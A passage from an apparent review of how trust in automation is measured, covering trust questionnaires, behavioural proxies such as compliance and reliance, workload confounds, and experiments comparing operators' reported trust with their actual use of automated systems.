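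A single score can hide differences that a designer needs to know about. Suppose a new supervisor has no opinion and gives every item a 2. Her reversed distrust items count as 6, so her overall score is 3.67. An experienced colleague has seen the drone do some things very well and others very badly. She gives the trust items 5 and the distrust items an average of 6.2, which also produces an overall score of 3.67. The new supervisor needs experience or information, while her colleague may already be well calibrated and want the winch fixed.

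The two factors could nevertheless be an artefact of the wording. All the distrust items are worded negatively and all the trust items positively, and people sometimes respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. Psychologists have seen the same split in usability questionnaires, where nobody thinks there are two separate things to measure. Both teams acknowledge this. Scharowski and colleagues reply that there are theoretical reasons for separating trust from distrust, and that positive feelings had a moderate positive correlation with trust but only a weak negative one with distrust. They strongly advise against a single score, but McGrath and colleagues average all 12 items and consider the result fit for use.

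The statistics alone can't show whether distrust is merely low trust, but reporting the two scores separately is fairly clearly the better practical choice. It takes no extra work, and readers who want a single score can combine the two themselves, but they can't recover the separate scores from a published average.

### How the questions shape the answers

The Jian checklist may also overstate trust. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* and found that its ratings skewed towards the positive end. They also found at least 100 reports that had used the checklist in its original form, so the problem may affect a lot of published research.

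If the bias raises everybody's score by about the same amount, a designer can still compare supervisors with each other, or the same supervisors before and after a change. But she can't take a score above the midpoint of 4 as evidence that a supervisor trusts the system more than they distrust it. The bias could also hide increases in trust, because people who already score near 7 have little room to rise.

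Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. *Who's a yea-sayer* (2022) reports several studies in which people who habitually trust others were more likely to agree with items on a wide range of subjects, which is a particular problem when measuring trust. Suppose this tendency adds one point to every rating a supervisor gives. Her score on the full Jian checklist rises by only 0.17, because the reversed items cancel most of the effect. On the three-item version, where every statement is positive, it rises by a whole point. So the negative items may have created a spurious second factor, but they also reduce this bias in the total score.

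Researchers often change the wording as well. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the questionnaires they use, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". They note that such terms can affect how people judge a technology, and that few researchers check the scale again afterwards. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of altered versions of the Jian checklist, likewise warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine the validation. Rewording is hard to avoid entirely. Scharowski and colleagues themselves replaced "system" with "AI", and the short scale from McGrath and colleagues refers to "the AI assistant", which would need to be changed for operators who supervise drones.

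Many researchers don't start from an existing scale. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* found that newcomers in particular tend to write their own questions without validating them. Their own questions may fit the job better, since a supervisor can answer "Would you let this drone land in a gust without watching?" more easily than a question about its integrity. But if one company asks that and another asks about dependability, nobody can tell which company's supervisors have more trust. A sensible compromise is to use an established scale unchanged and add a few questions specific to the job, scored separately.

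When an operator works with several machines, such as twelve drones, "the system" in a questionnaire could mean one drone, all twelve or the software that runs them. At a minimum, the questionnaire should name the machine or function it is about. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the related concern that existing surveys, which were designed for trust between people or trust in automation, may miss what is distinctive about teams that include autonomous machines.

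### What a score of 5 means

Suppose a supervisor's rating of her trust in a drone rises from 3 to 4 after a software update, and a colleague's rises from 5 to 6. Their trust may not have risen by the same amount, because the numbers may show only order, with 4 meaning more trust than 3 and 6 more than 5. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so one thing can be called twice as heavy as another.

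Averages can mislead when the scale is only ordinal. If two supervisors both rate their trust in display A at 4, and two others rate their trust in display B at 2 and 7, display B has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. But if a rating of 7 represents only one unit more trust than a 4, and the lower ratings are evenly spaced, the true values for display B are 2 and 5. Their average is 3.5, so display A now ranks higher, even though the supervisors' answers and the order of those answers are the same.

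Percentages are worse, because they depend on where the numbering starts, even if the answers are evenly spaced. On a scale numbered from 1 to 7, a rise from 4 to 5 looks like 25 per cent more trust. If the same seven boxes were numbered from 0 to 6, the same two answers would be 3 and 4, a rise of 33 per cent.

Wei, Bolton and Humphrey studied the measurement properties of trust ratings, using people's ratings of their trust in drones on search tasks. They concluded that the ratings are best treated as ordinal, that analysts can treat them as interval in most situations, and that they are unlikely to form a ratio scale. On that view, comparing averages is usually tolerable, particularly when the difference is large, but "30 per cent more trust" is meaningless. Cautious analysts can also report how many operators gave each answer, which requires no assumption about the spacing between answers.

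Calibration is harder to measure because it requires comparing trust with what the system can do. There is no rule for deciding whether 5.2 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in software that makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 drops. A useful supplement to a trust scale is to ask supervisors how many mistakes they expect in the next 1,000 drops and compare their answers with the software's record. This measures an expectation rather than the whole attitude, but the answers are in the same units as the record.

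### During the task or afterwards

Researchers usually give operators the questionnaire after the task. This avoids interrupting them, but it produces a single score for a period in which their trust may have fallen sharply and recovered. Their answers may also depend heavily on what happened last.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment that measured trust repeatedly. Seventy-five people did 40 rounds of a memory test with the help of an automated aid. In each round they picked the picture they thought they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then marked their trust on a line, giving up to 40 readings per person. The readings showed outcome bias, meaning that people adjusted their trust partly according to how the round turned out, and not only according to how well the aid had done. A single questionnaire at the end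 could not have shown these adjustments. *The more you know* (2019) describes two experiments in a more realistic setting, a driving simulator, where people rated their trust several times during an automated drive. The car asked them to take over and, for some of them, malfunctioned.

Repeated questioning creates its own problems. McGrath and colleagues warn that answering 12 items interrupts people's work with a system and may influence it. A supervisor who has just rated her trust in a drone may start watching it more closely, which changes the behaviour researchers want to explain. An interruption that is harmless in a memory test could be dangerous for somebody supervising twelve aircraft in flight, especially when her trust is most likely to change.

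For operators at work, it seems best to combine a full scale before and after a shift with a single question at natural pauses, such as after a delivery. The single question is cruder, but it is there to track changes in each person's answers. If some operators work without the extra questions, the company can compare how often the two groups step in to find out whether asking has changed what they do.

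## Operator actions used as signs of trust

Software can log what operators do without interrupting them, so a drone company probably already has a record of every takeover and dismissed alert. Researchers use such actions as observable stand-ins for trust, called behavioural proxies.

Take an invented log of one supervisor's shift. The software raised 20 alerts, each with a recommended action such as holding position, and she acted on 15 of them. There were also 80 five-minute periods with no alert, and in 72 of these she left the drones alone. Finally, 60 optional tasks came up, such as planning a route around a closed road. She could do each one herself or give it to the software, and she gave it 40. The log therefore yields three proxies:

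- compliance = 15 / 20 = 0.75
- reliance = 72 / 80 = 0.90
- delegation = 40 / 60 = 0.67

These three figures don't share a scale because each has a different kind of opportunity in its denominator, so we can't conclude from them that she trusts the software more in quiet periods than with route planning. Each figure also has explanations that don't involve trust.

### Nine actions and their rival explanations

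*Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists nine behavioural measures. Some count as signs of trust and others as signs of distrust.

| Action | How to compute it | Why researchers read it as trust or distrust | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Quiet periods left alone ÷ all quiet periods | She expects the system to cope | Heavy workload, inattention, a ban on manual control, automatic control as the default |
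| Compliance | Alerts or recommendations acted on ÷ all of them | She believes the system is right | She had already reached the same decision, a company rule, a one-click "accept" button |
| Delegation | Optional tasks handed over ÷ all optional tasks | She gives up control when she could have kept it | Dull tasks, lack of time, low skill, a box ticked in advance |
| Intervention | Takeovers ÷ opportunities to take over | Distrust: she expects to do better herself | High skill, boredom, bad weather, a wish to stay in practice |
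| Verification | Outputs checked ÷ all outputs | Distrust: she wants proof | Spare time, high stakes, orders to check, cheap checks |
| Decision time | Seconds from recommendation to decision | A quick decision suggests she sees no need to think it over | An easy case, hurry, a habit of clicking through |
| Response time | Seconds from an event to her first reaction | A slow reaction suggests she had stopped watching | Tiredness, heavy workload, a badly placed display |
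| Stakes invested | Money sent to the machine in a game ÷ money available | She makes herself vulnerable to it | A taste for gambling, generosity, stakes too small to matter |
| Combined performance | Correct joint decisions ÷ all decisions, with a reliable system | She must be following a system that is right | Her own skill, an easy task |

Delegation is usually a stronger sign of trust than reliance because it takes a deliberate act. Reliance can be passive. If the drones fly themselves by default, a supervisor who is away from her desk still has a reliance of 1.00. This difference depends on the interface, though. If the planning screen opens with "let the software do it" already ticked, she can also delegate by doing nothing.

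How often operators take an action also depends on how much effort it requires. A supervisor who can check a landing site by glancing at a camera picture will check more often than one who has to telephone the customer. Some experimenters control for this by attaching a fixed penalty to each check, such as the 30-second penalty in one study that *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes. Without such a control, a company that installs a better camera might see more checking and wrongly infer that its supervisors trust the system less.

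Combined performance is the least direct of the nine signs of trust. Suppose the software is always right about where to lower a parcel, and a supervisor working alone is right 80 per cent of the time. If she follows the software in a share *w* of cases, chosen without regard to difficulty, and her own judgement in the rest, her expected score is *w* + 0.8(1 − *w*). A score of 0.95 then implies that she followed the software 75 per cent of the time. But a colleague who is right 95 per cent of the time on her own could get the same score while ignoring the software.

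The trust game, which economists introduced in 1995, takes place outside the operator's work. A player might receive $10 and send $6 to a partner, which gives a stake of 0.60. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Researchers usually run the game after people have worked with a machine, so that the stake reflects the trust they have built up. The game is an odd test of trust in a drone, however, because a supervisor may be sure that her drone can land in a gust but have no idea how much money it would return.

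### Choices hidden in the counting

Even with the nine formulas fixed, the results depend on what an analyst counts as an opportunity. The supervisor intervened in 8 of her 80 quiet periods, which gives a reliance of 0.90. If the analyst divides the same time into 400 one-minute periods, and each intervention falls within a single minute, the supervisor left the drones alone in 392 of them, and her reliance is 0.98. Companies can't compare reliance rates unless they divide time in the same way.

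Intervention over the same periods is 8 / 80 = 0.10, or 1 minus reliance. A designer who reports high reliance and low intervention as separate evidence is therefore counting the same eight events twice.

An average can also hide the order of events. A supervisor with a compliance of 0.75 may have ignored an occasional alert throughout the shift, or she may have acted on the first 15 alerts, found that the fifteenth was false, and ignored the last five. Only the second pattern suggests that her trust changed. Dividing actions into "used" and "not used" also loses detail because, as Lee and See point out, automation often has many modes and people often depend on it to varying degrees. For example, a supervisor who lets a drone continue but halves its speed fits neither category.

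Compliance has a problem of its own, which is that people may follow a recommendation they would have thought of anyway. Suppose that in 12 of the 20 alerts the supervisor had already decided to do what the software then recommended. In the other 8 she had a different plan, and changed it 3 times. She agreed with the software 15 times, but it changed her mind only 3 times out of 8. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how trust affects the use of AI advice, calls this second figure the switch rate:

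switch rate = times the person changed to the system's answer / times the person's first answer differed from it

Here it is 3/8, or 0.38, half the compliance figure of 0.75. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly warn that agreement alone doesn't show how the advice influenced people.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the system's estimate:

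weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate)

If the supervisor thinks a battery will last 10 more minutes, the software estimates 20, and she settles on 15, the weight is 5 / 10 = 0.5. Both measures require her to give an answer before she sees the advice. This is easy to arrange in an experiment, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure with more than one step. It is much harder when a drone is caught in a gust, because typing in a first opinion would delay her reading the alert. Logs from real work will therefore usually show whether she agreed with the advice, but not whether she changed her mind because of it.

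Response times are the hardest proxies to interpret because a quick reaction can count as trust or as distrust. Quick acceptance of a recommendation suggests that the supervisor saw no need to examine it, while a quick reaction to a drone failure suggests that she was watching for trouble. In *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023) had participants spend an hour on a simulated search-and-rescue mission with drones and ground robots. They counted fast replies to the robots' messages as less trust because a fast reply suggests that the person is alert to possible problems. Somebody who saw the same reply as a decision about a request might have scored it the other way. Both readings are plausible, so researchers should choose one before they see the data and give a reason that fits the task.

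Ficke and colleagues also count how often participants accept a robot's request for assistance (more trust), open a menu of performance statistics (less trust) and send a robot a nudge to work faster or more carefully (less trust). They planned to check these proxies against questionnaires but were still collecting data when they published. The check may be harder because participants can't clear rubble or reach rooftops themselves, so they have to work with the robots to finish the mission even if they don't trust them.

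### The same trust on a busier shift

Workload is perhaps the most important rival explanation, because it affects nearly every proxy and changes from hour to hour. If the company doubles the supervisor's workload by having her answer customers' calls as well, these measures could change even though her trust, the drones, the weather and the numbers of alerts, quiet periods and optional tasks stay the same.

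On the ordinary shift she compared every alert with the camera image and dismissed the five that looked wrong. Now she has time to check only eight alerts and dismisses two. Six of her eight interventions had been small improvements, such as smoothing a turn, and she no longer makes those. She had kept 20 of the optional tasks mainly because she likes planning routes, and she now keeps only six.

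| Proxy | Ordinary shift | Busy shift |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 15 / 20 = 0.75 | 18 / 20 = 0.90 |
| Reliance | 72 / 80 = 0.90 | 78 / 80 = 0.98 |
| Delegation | 40 / 60 = 0.67 | 54 / 60 = 0.90 |
| Verification of alerts | 20 / 20 = 1.00 | 8 / 20 = 0.40 |

All four figures have moved in the direction that researchers associate with greater trust, but they agree only because the phone calls affected them all. Using several proxies adds little evidence of trust when the same alternative explanation could account for all of them.

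Workload could also move the two proxies in opposite directions. If acting on an alert took two minutes of manual work, the busy supervisor might act on only 10 of the 20, and her compliance would fall to 0.50 while her reliance rose. The analyst might then mistake her lack of time for less trust in the alerts and more trust in the flying.

Low workload can also make checking a misleading sign of distrust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites evidence that under-stimulated people may check a system routinely. A company that compared shifts might therefore infer the least trust on the quietest nights. Recording workload, such as the number of calls answered each hour, alongside operators' actions would at least let the company compare equally busy shifts.

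### False alarms and misses

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is how an operator responds when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how she responds when it is silent. A system's mistakes can also cause the two to change separately.

An alarm system can warn of a problem that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or fail to warn of a real one (a miss). False alarms make each warning less informative, so they should reduce compliance. Misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less informative. If a drone's obstacle alarm often goes off for shadows but never misses a real obstacle, a sensible supervisor will check before acting on a warning but needn't worry while the alarm is quiet.

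Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people respond this selectively. Over 80 half-minute trials, 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge went out of its safe range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave 32 false alarms, and one had an alarm that missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students with imperfect alarms which kind of mistake to expect.

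| | Perfect alarm | False-alarm group | Miss group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were right | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Agreement with true alarms | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Seconds to respond to a true alarm | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with correct silences | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The effects of misses matched the theory's predictions. Students in the miss group agreed with the alarm less often when it was silent, and they caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. But they responded to its rare warnings as quickly as students with a perfect alarm did.

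False alarms reduced compliance, but counting only responses to true alarms would have missed most of the effect. Students in the false-alarm group still agreed with 93 per cent of true alarms, but took about four times as long to respond, probably because they read the gauge first. They also agreed with 35 per cent of false alarms. Their compliance across all alarms was about 0.67, compared with 0.96 for students with a perfect alarm. Much of that drop came from correctly rejecting false alarms.

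More surprisingly, false alarms also reduced reliance. In this group, silence always meant that nothing was wrong, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Their agreement with silence was almost the same as with a perfect alarm (0.92 against 0.93), but they followed the moving target much less accurately, even while the alarm was quiet. They were apparently watching the gauge when they didn't need to. The log of a drone supervisor who behaved this way would show her leaving her drones alone, and the effect of her extra checking would appear only in her other work.

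Dixon and Wickens had already seen signs of this pattern in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, where pilots flew a simulated drone while an alarm monitored its systems, but the statistical evidence was weak. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may come to see the whole system as error-prone without distinguishing between its mistakes. They also suggest that the frequent sounds may simply have drawn attention to the gauge, for reasons unrelated to trust. The experiment had about eight students in each group, too few to tell which explanation is right, and Dixon and colleagues accept that a single process could still account for the data.

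The experiment is a good reason to report compliance and reliance separately, since an average could stay level while one rose and the other fell. It is also a reason to use the word "trust" carefully. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms and misses affect operators' trust differently, but they report only what people did, and checking a warning that is wrong 44 per cent of the time is sensible however much an operator trusts the system. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that trust explains the link between false alarms and compliance but not the link between misses and reliance. If that is right, compliance is the better sign of trust in an alarm, at least when people clearly have a choice about depending on it and recognise the risk of not doing so.

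### Trust minus self-confidence

People can also trust a system equally and treat it differently because they differ in confidence in their own skill. In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, proposed a simple rule. Write *T* for an operator's trust in the automation and *S* for her confidence in doing the job by hand:

- if *T* > *S*, she uses the automation;
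- if *S* > *T*, she takes manual control.

Suppose two supervisors rate their trust in a drone at 5 out of 7. One learned to fly last month and rates her own flying at 3, so she leaves the drone alone. The other has flown for years and rates hers at 6, so she takes over. An analyst with only the log of their actions would wrongly conclude that the novice trusts the drone more.

The rule also means that a change in skill can look like a change in trust. If the company sends the novice on a flying course and her self-confidence rises from 3 to 6, she will start taking over more often. A designer who saw only the rise in interventions might try to reassure her about the drone, even though her trust in it hasn't changed. An experienced supervisor who gets out of practice may take over less and less often without trusting the drone more.

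*Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that Lee and Moray also accounted for operators' leaning towards manual control and their dislike of switching in either direction. To see how this could affect a log, suppose a supervisor's self-confidence stays at 4. She switches to automatic control only when *T* − *S* rises above 1.5, and back to manual only when it falls below −0.5. These thresholds are invented.

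| Time | Trust (*T*) | *T* − *S* | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 6 | 2 | Automatic |
| 10:00 | 4 | 0 | Automatic |
| 11:00 | 3 | −1 | Manual |
| 12:00 | 5 | 1 | Manual |

At 10:00 the operator uses the automation with a trust of 4, and at 12:00 she flies by hand with a trust of 5. Inferring her trust from the log would put those two times in the wrong order. It would also miss the fall from 6 to 4, because she didn't act on it. Her reluctance to switch makes each takeover more informative, since her trust must have fallen some way before she took over, but it makes long periods without a takeover less informative.

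The rule still leaves out the stakes, and people tend to depend more on themselves when the risk is high. It also leaves out the other eleven drones, which the supervisor must neglect while she flies one by hand. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, adds task difficulty as another influence. The more influences there are, the less an analyst can infer about trust from a single action. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* calls this an example of the inverse problem in psychology, the difficulty of inferring causes from behaviour. Statistical models are a more formal way to attempt that inference.

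### Defining trust as use

One way to avoid the problem is to define trust as the behaviour itself. In *A Heuristic-Based Framework for Assessing Operator Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2015), Jackson, Vincent and colleagues took roughly this approach, with a working definition of trust as "adoption of and reliance on the system". They were developing guidelines at Draper Laboratory, a US engineering organisation, for systems such as unmanned military aircraft. Lee and See mention earlier writers who defined trust in terms of behaviour, including Meyer in 2001.

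An operational definition like this, which identifies a thing with the procedure for measuring it, has several advantages. If trust is defined as reliance, a reliance of 0.90 is the supervisor's trust and needs no interpretation. Two analysts with the same log and the same counting rules will get the same answer. The supervisor can't distort it by telling her employer what it wants to hear, as she could on a questionnaire. An organisation that is paying for a system may also care more about whether people will use it than about how they feel.

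Jackson and colleagues, however, define adoption as the operator's willingness to use the system, and reliance as her willingness to rely on it for mission-critical tasks. Willingness is a state of mind, not a behaviour, so even these definitions leave something to infer from the log.

The main objection to a purely behavioural definition of trust is that it can't explain why people use things they distrust. If trust means use, "she used it because she trusted it" is circular and "she used it although she distrusted it" is a contradiction. Yet people do say they use things they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who were sceptical of AI's answers but used it heavily because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. They consulted their teaching assistants less than AI, although they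 trusted them more. One student called AI terrible at mathematics but said it was the only option at two in the morning.

Eight interviews can't establish how common this is, and Pal and colleagues relied on what the students said about their use. A defender of the behavioural definition could also reply that the students did trust AI for some purposes. One of them said she could check its answers privately, and using an answer after checking it requires little trust. But a much larger survey, of more than 49,000 developers in 2025 by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, points the same way. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84 per cent were using AI tools or planned to, while 46 per cent distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33 per cent trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 per cent must have distrusted the tools and still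 used them or planned to, because 84 and 46 per cent add up to 130 per cent. One possible reason, reported in Cawley's *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss* (2026), is that most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use AI.

The behavioural definition also gives poor predictions when conditions change. Suppose two supervisors both have a reliance of 0.90, but one trusts her drones and the other doesn't, and leaves them alone only because she spends most of the shift on the telephone. If the company hires somebody to take the calls, the first supervisor will probably carry on much as before, while the second may begin taking over whenever the wind rises, and her reliance may fall to 0.60. An analyst who had recorded equal trust would have had no reason to expect this, and would have to record it as a loss of trust even though the second supervisor hadn't trusted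 the drones before.

Researchers could define trust as what operators do under standard conditions, such as a normal workload, a free choice and a known level of risk. This would be a clear improvement, and a good experiment does something similar. But the definition would still depend on the operator's attitude, which has to be inferred. The obvious reason to exclude an overloaded supervisor, or one under orders, is that her use of the system doesn't reflect what she thinks of it.

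Most of the recent literature distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, argues that the weight of advice, which researchers had used as a more objective measure of trust, measures reliance instead. It considers questionnaires suitable for measuring trust and logged actions suitable for measuring reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), on how people check AI answers in real conversations, observes that chat records show what users say next but largely not what they privately believe. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, found several studies in which questionnaire results and behaviour disagreed.

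The questionnaire may still be wrong when it disagrees with the supervisors' actions, since people can misjudge or misreport their own attitudes. But defining trust as use would make the disagreement impossible to detect. A company that only wants to forecast next month's takeovers, with the same staff, rules and workload, can use the log without referring to trust. If it plans to change the staff, rules or workload, it should record them alongside the actions and also ask the supervisors how far they trust the drones.

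## Experiments that compare what operators say with what they do

Researchers can test whether operators' actions indicate how much they trust automation by letting them choose between automatic and manual control, asking how much they trust the automation, and comparing their answers with their choices. An influential early report found a close match, but most later experiments have found a weak one.

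### The pasteurisation plant

The founding experiments used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* and described how the plant works. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, while cooler milk returns to the vat and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator controls the heater by hand and tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible. She can set the pump rate herself or leave it to an automatic controller.

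The computer records how long the operator leaves the controller on. After each run, she answers questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a line from "not at all" to "extremely high". The experimenter can also make the pump malfunction. In Jieun Lee's version, it sometimes pumped 10 per cent more than requested or varied at random, and its display could be wrong in the same ways.

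*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with the original plant. Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered operators' trust, even a fault that made no difference to the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to separate components. If the same is true of drones, a supervisor who sees a winch lower a parcel badly may also doubt that it will wind the cable back in, but still trust the navigation. Operators' actions matched their ratings. They used the automation they trusted and worked by hand when they distrusted it, and Muir and Moray described the correlation between trust and use as high.

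A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one quantity doesn't help to predict the other. Patton, who collected the correlations from this literature, lists 0.71 for Muir and Moray's second experiment and −0.16 from the same article, each based on six operators. With so few people, 0.71 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to nearly 1. The experiments were a good reason to investigate further, but they were too small to show how strong the relationship is.

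John Lee and Neville Moray also used a pasteurisation plant. They published in 1992, before Muir and Moray, who had run their experiments earlier. According to Jieun Lee, operators' trust fell to its lowest point after a fault, then began to recover while the fault continued, but didn't return to its previous level. John Lee's dissertation from this work, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that the effects of a fault on trust were spread over several trials.

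John Lee's dissertation also examined how operators divided the work between themselves and three automatic controllers. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal leaning accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use. The fit is strong, but trust doesn't explain all of it, because models of this type normally also include what an operator did on earlier trials, and people tend to carry on as before.

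The correlations across people look very different. Patton lists three from Lee and Moray's 1992 study of 18 operators, all between −0.17 and −0.23. If there was any relationship, operators who trusted the automation more used it slightly less.

Jieun Lee's attempt to replicate Muir and Moray's findings also gave less clear-cut results. Twelve students took part, but the analysis excluded three who crashed the plant. Random errors in the display lowered trust from 83 to 75 out of 100, but errors in the pump itself had no detectable effect. The students used automatic control more than the original operators had, which Jieun Lee attributes to changes in people's relationship with automation since the 1980s.

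### A low correlation across people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust and dependence. They found a quite low average correlation across people, and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation, gives an average correlation of 0.15 from 14 articles. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

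A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in dependence. Suppose a company picks two of its supervisors at random and predicts that the one who trusts her drones more also leaves them alone more. If trust and dependence are normally distributed, the prediction will be right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. If the correlation were 0.71, it would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

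The average is only approximate. It combines three behaviors that can have different causes: agreeing with an alarm, staying passive when the alarm is silent, and switching a machine on. One article supplies five of the 25 correlations with dependence and about half of the combined sample. Another reported a significant correlation for reliance but omitted the figure for compliance, which was not significant. Omissions like this tend to make the average too high, so they don't help explain why it is low.

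Patton also looked for experiments on how workload affects the relationship between reported trust and behavior, but found only a few, and their results conflicted. In one, people with a heavier workload reported more trust and complied more, but relied on the system most when the workload was light.

Results were more consistent when experimenters changed how reliable the automation was. Trust and dependence both tended to rise with reliability, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose about twice as fast. A designer who judged an update by the change in ratings might therefore overestimate the change in dependence. I doubt this ratio holds everywhere, because it depends on how ratings and actions are put on a common scale.

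### Following a change without ranking people

Trust ratings and reliance can correlate weakly across people even when both respond to a system's reliability. Suppose four supervisors rate their trust in their drones from 1 to 7 before and after a software update that makes the drones more reliable, and a log records how much each supervisor relies on them.

| Supervisor | Trust before | Trust after | Reliance before | Reliance after |
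|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

After the update, everyone's trust rating rises by one point and everyone's logged reliance rises by 0.05, so the two measures move in the same direction. But the correlation between them across the four supervisors is exactly zero, both before and after. C trusts the drones more than A does but takes over more often, perhaps because C is a better pilot. Skill, caution and a habit of giving high marks all affect a comparison between A and C, but they mostly cancel out when the company compares A's own results before and after the update.

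The company could therefore use ratings from the same supervisors to check whether an update had changed their trust, but it shouldn't use them to decide which supervisors are likely to leave a failing drone alone. The zero correlation also doesn't show that trust has no effect on what supervisors do, because in this example trust could be why all four changed.

A group's average trust rating can also change clearly with the quality of a system. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people gave an average trust rating of 3.14 to highly reliable advice and 2.30 to less reliable advice, a difference of more than one standard deviation. The experimenters also varied transparency, meaning how much the system revealed about its advice. Greater transparency cut the average time for a correct decision from 18.0 seconds to 13.5 but had no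 detectable effect on trust ratings. An analyst who treated quick decisions as a sign of trust would have inferred an increase that the ratings didn't show.

### Seventeen army aviators

Many of these experiments used students or people recruited online, but Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a simulator at the Army's aeromedical laboratory. In each trial, they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time.

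Automation was available for every task. Ranes and colleagues counted it as delegation when an aviator switched the automation on unprompted, and as compliance when the aviator did so after a prompt, which appeared when performance fell below a threshold. They also recorded the share of time the automation was on. They set its reliability at 70 per cent in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two.

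Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about how readily they trusted automation in general. After each trial, they completed the 12-item Jian checklist. Aviators with more general trust also reported more trust after the trials (p = .047), but neither score predicted what they did. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no relationship, and researchers usually look for a value below .05.

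| Measure of use | p-value for general trust | p-value for trust after a trial | What did predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | .738 | .990 | Type of task |
| Compliance | .716 | .386 | Workload |
| Time with automation on | above .48 | above .48 | Delegation and compliance |

Each task came up 68 times, once per trial for each aviator. The aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. Compliance didn't vary detectably by task, but the aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier. Their workload ratings averaged about 21 when they accepted and 16 when they didn't.

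The study had only 17 people, so it provides almost no evidence against a weak relationship between trust and use, though it is decent evidence against a very strong one. If the true correlation across people were 0.15, as in Patton's average, a simple test on 17 people would detect it about 9 per cent of the time, and researchers would need roughly 350 people to detect it 80 per cent of the time. The same test on 17 people would detect a true correlation of 0.7 about 90 per cent of the time. These figures are approximate because Ranes and colleagues used a more complicated analysis with several observations per aviator. The repeated trials give more information about post-trial trust, but each aviator still has only one score for general trust.

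The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both good enough. The aviators may instead not have noticed the difference, which the simulator created by changing how quickly and closely the automation responded. That might be hard to spot in five minutes with four tasks to do. If so, they had little reason to trust the automation more in one trial than another, and the experiment was a weak test of whether changes in trust affect use. Measured use did vary with workload and type of task, so the measures were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

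Aviators scored about one point higher for every extra 10 per cent of the time they kept the automation on, but they didn't report a lower workload. Delegation was also more strongly associated with time on automation than compliance was. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people stay with automation longer when they choose it freely. A simpler explanation is that the prompts appeared only after performance had slipped, so there may have been less of the trial left to use the automation.

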